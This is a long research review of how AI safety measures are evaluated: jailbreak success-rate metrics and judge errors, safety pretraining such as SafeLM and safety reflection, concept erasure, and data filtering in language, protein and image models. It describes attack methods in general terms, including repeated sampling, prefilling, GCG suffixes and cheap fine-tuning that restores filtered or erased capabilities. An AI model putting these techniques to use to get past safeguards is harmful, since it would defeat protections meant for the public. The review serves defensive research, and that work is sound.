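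### What an attack success rate depends on

Researchers often allow several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. For n requests with up to K replies each, the rate is

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

where J(i, t) is 1 if the judge counts reply t to request i as harmful, and 0 otherwise. More attempts can only raise this rate. If every attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time.

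Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. None succeeded in the basic test, but a model that refuses a request once may still answer if the request is repeated. When the researchers sent each request 100 times, all 50 succeeded according to a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, and half succeeded according to a language model that also scores how specific and convincing a reply is.

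The two judges' results differed even more for requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the phrase-matching judge counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while the language-model judge counted 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers examined, the model had only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

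Better judges also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human judges on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would count about 17% more successful jailbreaks than the human judges did. Three chat models used as judges had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65, and the worst missed 94% of the harmful replies. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for a judge's precision can move an attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

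Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these errors can distort a comparison between models. If a model's true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the judge's recall and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts. In their example, two models both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. It still reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. This could affect tests of filtering. A model that has read little harmful text may give vaguer harmful replies, which a judge might score differently.

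Test results also depend on the choice of requests. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought only one of ten requests about politics would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, so a model that refuses all ten gets a better score without being safer.

### Fixed requests and adaptive attacks

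Most comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models use the same fixed requests for every model. An adaptive attack instead searches for an input that works on a particular model. One widely used method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to find a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. Li and colleagues' automated attack also used the weights in this way.

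In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This exploits a weakness found by Qi and colleagues, which is that safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. A model that refuses nearly every fixed request can still fail against either kind of attack, so those refusals are weak evidence that it will withstand a determined attacker.

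### How SafeLM learned from harmful text

Maini and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far, using SafeLM, a family of models with 1.7 billion parameters. The models use the design of SmolLM2, a small open model, and learned from educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. The researchers added the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and educational articles described earlier, and call the articles "moral education" data. In the dialogues, they replaced the user and assistant labels with people's names or roles such as student and teacher to vary the examples.

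They also used a harmfulness tag, a special marker that a program inserts at random positions in text the safety classifiers scored as unsafe. The markers make up 5% of the text's length, which gave better results than 3% or 10%. The program never adds them to safe text, so the model learns to predict the marker near harmful material. The tagged models therefore train on some unsafe text that an ordinary filter would delete.

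A procedure called SafeBeam uses the tag to steer the model away from harmful text as it writes. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations of a reply and calculates, for each one, the probability that the next token would be the tag. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the rest. If four continuations have tag probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%, SafeBeam drops the last two, even if they are more fluent. But it always drops half, so if all four are harmful, it still keeps some of them.

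After pretraining, every model was trained on the same mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples, with some tagged examples added for the tagged models. The model pretrained on unfiltered text therefore also had normal refusal training, so the comparison is fair to suppression and tests whether changing the pretraining data adds anything to what developers already do.

### Success rates at three stages

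The researchers tested the models after pretraining, after safety training, and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For the first test, they turned harmful requests into unfinished passages for the models to continue. For the later tests, they used requests from four standard collections. They judged all responses with the classifier from one of these collections, HarmBench, which they instructed not to count vague or very short replies.

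| Stage | Unfiltered pretraining | SafeLM, ordinary decoding | SafeLM with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.4% |

After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so a developer who stopped testing there would have seen almost no reason to change the pretraining data. The difference between the filtered and unfiltered models reappeared after mathematics training, even though that training contained nothing harmful.

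Maini and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this compares models that differ in both training and decoding. Changes to training account for 15.8 of the 30.4 percentage points, and SafeBeam accounts for the other 14.6. Someone who downloads the model can leave SafeBeam out, so the 23.0% rate without it is more relevant to an open-weight release. They also write that SafeLM's rate rose only marginally after the mathematics training, but with ordinary decoding it rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

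The tag needed to be there from the start. When the researchers introduced it only during later fine-tuning, the rate after mathematics training was about 30% instead of 8%. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, they found no sign that their pretraining made the model less helpful.

### What each kind of data contributed

To separate the effects of the different kinds of data, Maini and colleagues trained a series of models. The first was trained on unfiltered text, the next on only the safest text, and each later model added one new kind of data. They measured the success rate after mathematics fine-tuning. The table also gives each model's average accuracy on nine tests of general ability, where the paper reports it.

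| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | not given |
| With moral-education articles added | 23.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone raised the rate by 5 points. Adding rewritten text then lowered it by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by a further 8.5 and moral-education articles by another 2.1. The paper's chart gives the final rate as 23.0%, but its text gives 20.0% and says that moral education brought the largest gain. That can't be right with either figure, because even a drop from 25.1% to 20.0% would be smaller than the drops from the other two additions.

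The rise from 38.8% to 43.8%, which critics of filtering can cite, came from an unusually strict filter that kept only text scoring 0 on Maini and colleagues' scale. A casual mention of alcohol scores 1. A brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs scores 2, as does mild medical advice from someone without professional backing. The filter therefore dropped many ordinary news stories and health pages, and the scoring programs also flagged about a quarter of the safe pages by mistake. A developer who wanted to remove slurs, threats and instructions for crimes would delete only the pages that score 4 or 5. The ablation did not include a model trained with only those pages removed, so it does not show what happens with a more typical filter.

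The paper's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The filtered model's general ability was almost unchanged, so it was probably not just a worse model. But every model saw harmful requests during safety training, so the filtered one had some knowledge of them. The ablation also gives only one rate for each recipe, so the 5-point difference could partly be chance. The researchers took these measurements after mathematics training, so the ablation mostly shows how well each model's refusals lasted. It does not show that the filtered model would have complied more often at release.

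In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of the released models. Models trained on unfiltered text or only on the safest text lost refusals, while those trained with the full combination kept most of them.

### When to introduce the new data

Maini and colleagues used their new data from the beginning of pretraining. Several of the same researchers compared different starting points in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text and refusals either from the start or after 20% or 60% of the tokens. The models trained only on safe text until then, and another model did so throughout. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without the harmfulness tag.

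With ordinary decoding, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, and the models that began receiving the new data 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest. Starting partway through also gave the best results after safety training, and starting at about 20% worked best after mathematics fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best on all these fixed requests. The researchers suggest that SafeBeam relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which the model has longer to learn if the tag is there from the start.

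The poor result for safe text alone matches SafeLM's ablation. The study is evidence that filtering works less well than filtering combined with new data, but it can't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing, because it did not include a model trained on unfiltered text.

The researchers also ran GCG separately against each model, a rare adaptive test of models with different pretraining data. With ordinary decoding, all the models were about equally easy to jailbreak, including the one that never received the new data, so the advantage on fixed requests did not carry over. With SafeBeam, the models that received the new data after 20% or 60% were much harder to jailbreak than those that received it immediately or never. A developer's choice of when to introduce the new data would therefore depend on which attack mattered most.

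Models that started earlier also saw more of the new data, so they differed in quantity as well as timing. But the researchers point out that the models with the most new data were not consistently the safest, which suggests that quantity alone does not explain the differences in safety.

The evidence is less clear on whether rewriting preserves facts that deletion would lose. The model that received rewritten text from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. But in SafeLM's ablation, adding rewritten text lowered the TriviaQA score from 34.6% to 33.0%. Introducing the new data early slightly reduced refusals of ordinary harmless requests with normal decoding but slightly increased them with SafeBeam.

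### Harmful answers from safe data

Even a perfect filter may not prevent harmful answers if a model can work them out from harmless facts. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented relations between drugs and their effects, where the researchers control everything a model reads. Saying that drug B leads to heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. The same fact counts as harmful when the model starts from the effect and names the drug, as in telling someone who wants to cause heart failure to use drug B.

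The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens. One model's data included drugs' side effects but left out every statement that went from a dangerous outcome back to the drug. After safety training, this model refused direct harmful requests, but it had still learned to link outcomes back to drugs from the statements about side effects. When the researchers wrote the opening of its reply, it gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43.2% of the time.

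Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. OpenAI made the same trade-off when it trained an early image model without pictures of people.

A model trained on rewritten versions of the harmful statements gave harmful answers even more often than the filtered one, at 43.0% and 62.0%. This seems to contradict SafeLM's ablation, in which rewriting helped. The results may differ because SafeLM's rewriting often softened or dropped details, as it did with the page about the lynchings in Duluth. In MedSafetyWorld, the rewritten statements describe the outcome as dangerous but presumably still link it to the drug, so a model can still learn the harmful fact from them.

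MedSafetyWorld is much simpler than the web, and its attack rates are not estimates for a real chatbot. Its facts also suit the argument particularly well, because anyone can turn a list of side effects into a list of poisons. The experiment is less relevant to abuse, which requires no specific facts.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

The researchers' alternative, safety reflection pretraining, leaves the text in place and adds safety labels at regular intervals. A program divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, a small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and the program inserts the label after the segment. An unsafe label also names the type of harm and is followed by a marker that ends the text. The model learns to predict these labels along with everything else, so when it writes a reply, it regularly labels what it has written and stops if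 the label is unsafe. Each label refers to the segment just before it, whereas SafeLM's tags appear at random positions and may come before the harmful passage.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with and without reflections, and gave both versions safety training. These models and SafeLM, which was also tested, refused nearly all direct requests. Prefilling and GCG attacks succeeded least often against the model trained with reflections, while both the ordinary model and SafeLM were easy to break. In MedSafetyWorld, reflection reduced the attack success rates to 7.6% with a prefilled opening and 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning, while accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%.

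The comparison with the ordinary model is better evidence for reflection than the comparison with SafeLM, because SafeLM had different pretraining and safety data. Another version learned to reflect only during safety training. In a test of how well the models judged replies, this version caught 80.4% of unsafe ones and had a precision of 97.8%. The model that had practised reflection throughout pretraining caught more, 91.2%, with slightly lower precision, 94.9%.

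Reflection works best when the developer controls the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the researchers mixed a few safety examples into the user's training data and prompted the model to begin each reply with a verdict. Nobody can impose these measures on people who download a model. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

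### What deletion contributes by itself

These experiments give little evidence that deletion alone makes a model refuse. In SafeLM's ablation, keeping only the safest text did not help and may have done some harm. A milder filter would probably do less harm, since Longpre and colleagues found that mild filters hardly affected recognition. However, nobody seems to have tested how a milder filter affects refusals. A filter meant to remove knowledge, such as O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, can still be useful without making the model refuse.

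The evidence for combining deletion with new data is better, at least for fixed requests and models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, but it does not show that the deletion was necessary. Maini and colleagues added their refusals and moral-education articles only to filtered text. They would also have had to add the same material to unfiltered text to find out what the filter contributed. In the reflection study, both versions of the model were trained on the same web pages, and the version trained with verdicts became safer without any further deletion. However, the publishers of those pages had already filtered them for quality and safety, so even this model was not trained on the raw web.

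All of these models are small by current standards, and there seems to be no published replication of SafeLM's ablation on a larger one. In June 2026, *Beyond Safe Data* described SafeLM as the only publicly available model of its kind. Outside researchers have tested its released weights, but those tests do not show whether training a new model with more parameters or different text would give the same result.

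The reflection study covered the widest range of model sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and models trained with its method resisted attacks best at every size. But among models that learned to reflect only during safety training, the larger ones were much better at judging unsafe text. If this trend continues beyond 4 billion parameters, changing the pretraining data may matter less for large models than for the small ones in these experiments.

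## Testing whether fine-tuning brings the removed material back

If OpenAI was right that adding material to a trained model is much easier than removing it, a little fine-tuning should undo suppression but not filtering. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning filtered models and suppressed models, either on the removed subject or on something harmless. The results matter most for open-weight models.

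### Erased concepts after training on dog photographs

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested concept erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used several methods to erase nudity, guns or Van Gogh's painting style, then fine-tuned each edited model on four photographs of a dog, as someone might do to generate pictures of their pet.

The table shows how often test prompts produced the erased concept. The researchers fine-tuned each model in three common ways, so the figures after fine-tuning are ranges.

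| Erasure method | Nudity: before | Nudity: after | Guns: before | Guns: after | Van Gogh: before | Van Gogh: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 44% | 34–57% | 2% | 6–24% | 2% | 6–10% |
| UCE | 28% | 53–58% | 8% | 10–14% | 2% | 2–6% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 17–30% | 0% | 10–14% | 2% | 8–10% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 12–14% | 4% | 4–8% | 8% | 8–10% |
| SHACE | 2% | 2–6% | 0% | 2–6% | 0% | 0–6% |

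Co-Erasing, which learns from pictures as well as words, almost eliminated nudity at first, but fine-tuning on the dog photographs brought much of it back. Its nudity rate rose from 12% to between 54% and 77% on prompts that a program had optimised to get round the erasure. The nudity figures overstate the harm, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. The gun figures are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each test used about 50 prompts. A rise from 2% to 6% could therefore be chance, but a rise from 2% to 24% is unlikely to be.

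### Erasure designed to survive fine-tuning

ResAlign and SHACE are both meant to make erasure last. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during erasure and trains the model to keep the concept suppressed afterwards. Li and colleagues object that this approach depends on which kinds of fine-tuning the developer simulates.

SHACE, their own method, is based on the observation that fine-tuning changes some attention heads much less than others. To find the stable ones, they fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and compared each head's output before and after. One of their measures is

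similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

where U₀ and U each contain the r directions in which the head's output varies most, before and after fine-tuning. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. In erased models that had been through fine-tuning, the stable heads were closer to the original model than other heads were. The researchers concluded that an erasure stored in these heads is easy to lose, so SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads and makes the erasure change other weights.

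The experiment is good evidence that freezing some heads helps, but weak evidence that they have to be the stable ones. Without freezing, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% after one kind of fine-tuning, compared with 6% for SHACE. But freezing 30 heads at random gave 4%, and so did freezing the 30 least stable heads. SHACE had the lowest rate on optimised prompts, at 16% compared with 42% and 38%, but most of that difference was already there before fine-tuning.

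SHACE also kept the gun rate at 4% under two kinds of fine-tuning that the researchers had not used to choose the heads, while ResAlign's rate rose to 12% and 14%. All of these tests fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method of this kind, including theirs, guarantees that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately trains the model on it.

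### Removing biology text from a language model

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering lasts longer than suppression after training. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on data without the documents the team's biology filter had caught. The models had the same design and training settings, so the differences between them come from the data. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model.

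The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions are only a stand-in, since knowing the answers is not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For a second test, they hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing at random would score about 25% on either test.

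| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword filter, with a classifier for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. General knowledge scores fell slightly with the stricter filter and hardly at all with the other. But the unfiltered model also scored poorly on the filtered subject, so the filters lowered scores there by only 8 to 12 percentage points. A stronger model would have more knowledge of the subject to lose, and might have more ways to infer what had been filtered out.

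Filtering was not clearly better than circuit breaking when attackers could change only the prompt. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions and against prompts that included 16 solved examples. Filtering did better when the answer options were hidden and, on average, against an automated search for text that would draw out the answers.

### Fine-tuning on biology papers and on Wikipedia

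The two methods differed much more after fine-tuning. The researchers trained each model on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subject in two passes, totaling 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The collection suited the test unusually well because it included papers that were used to write the WMDP-Bio questions.

The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. In their post for EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues call the result tamper-resistance, not tamper-robustness, because they expect enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge.

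When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text instead, circuit breaking again failed quickly, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, while the same fine-tuning could disable circuit breaking without anyone noticing.

One attack that altered the models' activations directly was surprisingly effective against filtering when the models were tested with multiple-choice questions. It did not work when the answer options were hidden, so the researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for choosing between answers.

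It is less clear how much protection 10,000 steps provide. The fine-tuning used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these runs would cost about $50 in rented computing, and that anyone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The second estimate may be slightly too low, since the runs reduced the gap without closing it, but a longer run would still be cheap.

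The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to require scarcer expertise. But they did not study how good a collection an attacker would need, and a smaller or less carefully chosen one might also work.

### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

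A filtered model can still use information in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the relevant summary in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

Models with circuit breaking did much worse even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking acts on the activations, so it does not matter whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it more resistant to solved examples and to direct changes to its activations.

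None of the models, including those that combined filtering with circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the relevant text. Fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and the text provided the knowledge that filtering had kept out. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds less danger when people can easily find the harmful information by searching. But a model could still make a difficult paper easier to use.

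For a closed-weight model, the ability to use information in the prompt could be an advantage. A company could filter dual-use biology out of the training data and connect the model to a database of that material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This would give filtering some of the flexibility that otherwise only suppression has.

The researchers also trained filtered models on false biology, hoping this would make correct biology harder to teach them later than filtering alone did. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers with errors, then added the altered papers to the last part of pretraining. This may have slowed later learning slightly, but it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

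### Removing children from an image model's data

Child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend that developers keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests how effective this kind of filtering is.

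Removing known CSAM alone is not enough, because image models can combine concepts that they learned separately. During training, a model learns how each part of a caption should change its noise prediction. It may learn "blue" from cars and "teapot" from white teapots. If the two concepts were independent, its prediction for a blue teapot would be

ε(blue teapot) = ε(no prompt) + [ε(blue) − ε(no prompt)] + [ε(teapot) − ε(no prompt)]

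Each bracket is the change that one concept makes. Real models are more complicated and get some combinations wrong, but the formula shows why a model can draw a blue teapot even if a filter has removed every picture of one. To prevent the combination, the filter has to remove pictures of blue things or pictures of teapots.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Testing with CSAM itself would have been illegal and unethical, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. The filter removed images of children and left images of adults wearing glasses.

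They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures, using hand-labelled samples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, and LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M that shows faces. The best detector used both the picture and the caption and found 93.9% of the children in the CC3M sample. It also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, so only about a third of the pictures it flagged showed a child.

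This detector removed 27% of the 2.3 million CC3M pictures and left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. In LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million pictures, it found 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000. Running a slightly better detector on LAION-Face would have cost an estimated $23,400 and taken more than 30 years if it processed one picture at a time.

The researchers then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. They kept the other settings the same, which nobody had done for Stable Diffusion 2. As is usual, they used a pretrained text encoder, so the filter did not affect what the encoder had learned.

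### Counting the attempts

Creţu and colleagues measured how many attempts a person would need to be fairly sure of getting the picture. They used the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts. If r is the chance that one attempt works, the measure is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the required certainty. Solving for n gives ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r), rounded up. If r is 0.2 and α is 0.9, ten attempts give a probability of 0.893, just too low, and eleven give 0.914, so n is 11.

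The researchers used a stricter α of 0.95, and people recruited online judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses. The filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts, so 22% to 24% of single attempts succeeded. The filtered LAION-Face model needed 9. When a program searched for more effective prompts, the attempts needed fell to 9 and 7, respectively.

To judge whether a defence is strong enough, the paper considers the total time an attacker needs:

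total time = t₁ + t₂ · n

where t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model and t₂ the time to make and check one picture. A closed-weight model is safe by this standard only if n is very large. For an open-weight model, t₁ should also be close to the time it would take to train a new model from scratch. Twelve attempts are far too few.

Filtering had some effect. The judges were much less confident that pictures from the filtered models showed a child wearing glasses, and the children they saw looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. But fine-tuning the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children removed most of this effect. The CC3M model then needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The age difference also shrank by at least half.

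### Fine-tuning after perfect filtering

The researchers wanted to know whether even a perfect detector, one that left no children in the data, would solve the problem. They needed a concept that was certainly missing from an existing model's training data, so they chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw it from its name or from 20 descriptions. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, but the model still succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts with a meaningless name.

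The test was small, a single researcher judged the pictures, and a cartoon cat is easy for a model that can already generate cats and cartoons. But the same reasoning applies to children, who resemble adults more than Sprigatito resembles most cats. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none.

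The word "none" fits the researchers' results after fine-tuning, but their experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to make the illegal material itself. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and the researchers say that CSAM is more complex. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a company that runs a closed-weight model can check prompts and pictures and block people who keep trying. However, the researchers expect filters to be even less effective on billions of pictures, because more pictures of children would remain in the data and larger models generalise better.

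### Effects on pictures of women and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things that appear in them. To measure this, the researchers had the models generate 50 pictures each of a woman, a mother and a playground. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the CC3M model was not. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, so most of its playgrounds probably had children in them. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so plenty of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

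The filtered models could still draw women. The LAION-Face model drew them less often as photographs and more often in styles such as painting. Both filtered models drew older mothers. Some mothers also became easier to draw, perhaps because the remaining training pictures were simpler. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not test this formally.

A detector with fewer false alarms fixed the problems with women and mothers on LAION-Face. On CC3M, however, the model trained on the filtered data had more trouble drawing playgrounds and produced more stylised pictures of mothers. General picture-quality scores hardly changed in most cases, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed these effects. A larger dataset would probably make playgrounds easier to draw again, but it would not correct the shift towards older mothers if the filter still removed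 more pictures of young ones.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a promising safeguard for open-weight models, while Creţu and colleagues found that it offers them no protection. They disagree partly because they define success differently. The biology filter succeeds if the fine-tuned model still scores below the unfiltered one, even if fine-tuning has raised its score. The child filter fails if someone can get one suitable picture in a few attempts. Repeated attempts are more useful for pictures than for facts, because anyone can pick out a suitable picture from twelve, but a person who gets twelve different answers to a biology question may not know which is right.

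The filtered models also had different amounts left to learn. A model trained on images of millions of adults has already learned about faces, skin, clothes and glasses, so fine-tuning only has to teach it how children differ from adults. A model that has learned general biology still can't identify which mutation a particular experiment found unless it is given that fact or can derive it.

The fine-tuning material also differs in how easy it is to get, since ordinary pictures of children are everywhere, while collecting the right scientific papers required experts. The child filter missed 6% to 13% of what it was meant to catch, whereas the biology keyword list missed about 2% in tests. But better detection alone cannot explain the difference in results, because fine-tuning brought the removed material back even after perfect filtering.

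### Newer evidence that filtered knowledge can return

Studies from 2026 make filtering look less durable, even for knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared filtering of medical text with RMU, a suppression method that pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. The researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Among models with 1.8 billion parameters, those trained with medical tokens replaced by blank markers needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, and those trained with loss masking needed three times as many. Models trained with document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, needed only 1.5 times as many.

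Glarou and Jaggi measured the absolute number of fine-tuning tokens needed to undo filtering in models with about a billion parameters. After document filtering, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, restored the unfiltered model's loss. This took 230,000 tokens after token filtering, and 150,000 after document filtering combined with RMU.

Their own method, DETER, trains the model against medical text while pretraining is still going on. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the documents that the filter removed. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

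ordinary step: θ → θ − η∇L(remaining text)

opposing step: θ → θ + cη∇L(medical text)

where θ stands for the weights, η sets the size of a step and c makes the opposing step larger, by a factor of 3 in their biggest model. The first lowers the loss on ordinary text and the second raises it on medical text. Restoring the unfiltered model's loss then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone. The advantage grew with size, from a factor of 3 in models with 113 million parameters. The method hardly affected loss on general web text, though it did more damage to biology than document filtering alone.

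Even after a twentyfold increase, the 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and someone who can download medical papers can easily collect that many. DETER improves on filtering, but it would not stop a determined person with the right data.

These numbers seem to contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models still had gaps after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that the studies measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes few examples, without learning many facts. Vocabulary and style help less with exam questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the DETER model remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one even after much longer fine-tuning. Recovery on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee recovery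 on another, and a developer who wants to keep out particular facts should test for those facts directly.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. These models help biologists develop medicines but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers remove viral proteins from the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without these proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and had a larger effect on larger models. However, most of the decline was in one family of viruses, and predictions for several other families hardly changed.

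The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins, which restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing and took about a billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of the pretraining total. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on other proteins, but probably not enough to discourage anyone from doing this. The cost rose with model size, which is somewhat reassuring for developers of larger models.

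### Testing the distinction between tendencies and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesized that the effects of filtering last for knowledge but not for tendencies, and they tested the claim about tendencies on the released SafeLM models. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and solved examples in the prompt could get past their safety training. These results are consistent with the rise in SafeLM's attack success rate after mathematics training.

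The comparison is still indirect because SafeLM is much smaller than the biology models, its training data was filtered differently, and it was tested on compliance instead of exam answers. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would filter abuse from one copy of a dataset and a technical subject from another, train the same model on each, and fine-tune both with equal effort.

The 2026 results mainly weaken the first half of the hypothesis. The table shows how much fine-tuning each study used and what that fine-tuning restored. The measures differ, so the table can't be used to rank the filters precisely.

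| Study | Removed material | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creţu and colleagues | Pictures of children | 1,000 pictures | As many attempts as the unfiltered model, or one more |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents | 100,000 tokens | Same loss on medical papers as the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | About a billion tokens | Same loss on viral proteins as the unfiltered model |
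| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents about biological threats | 305 million tokens | Still below the unfiltered model on exam questions |

The hypothesis is more defensible as a claim about degree. The effect of filtering lasts longer when a model must learn a lot of new information to regain the ability and that information is hard to obtain. Precise knowledge often takes a lot of new information to learn, but only some of that information is hard to obtain. Medical papers and protein sequences are public, so filtering them protects mainly against people who fine-tune for other purposes or who lack the skill to fine-tune a model on them.

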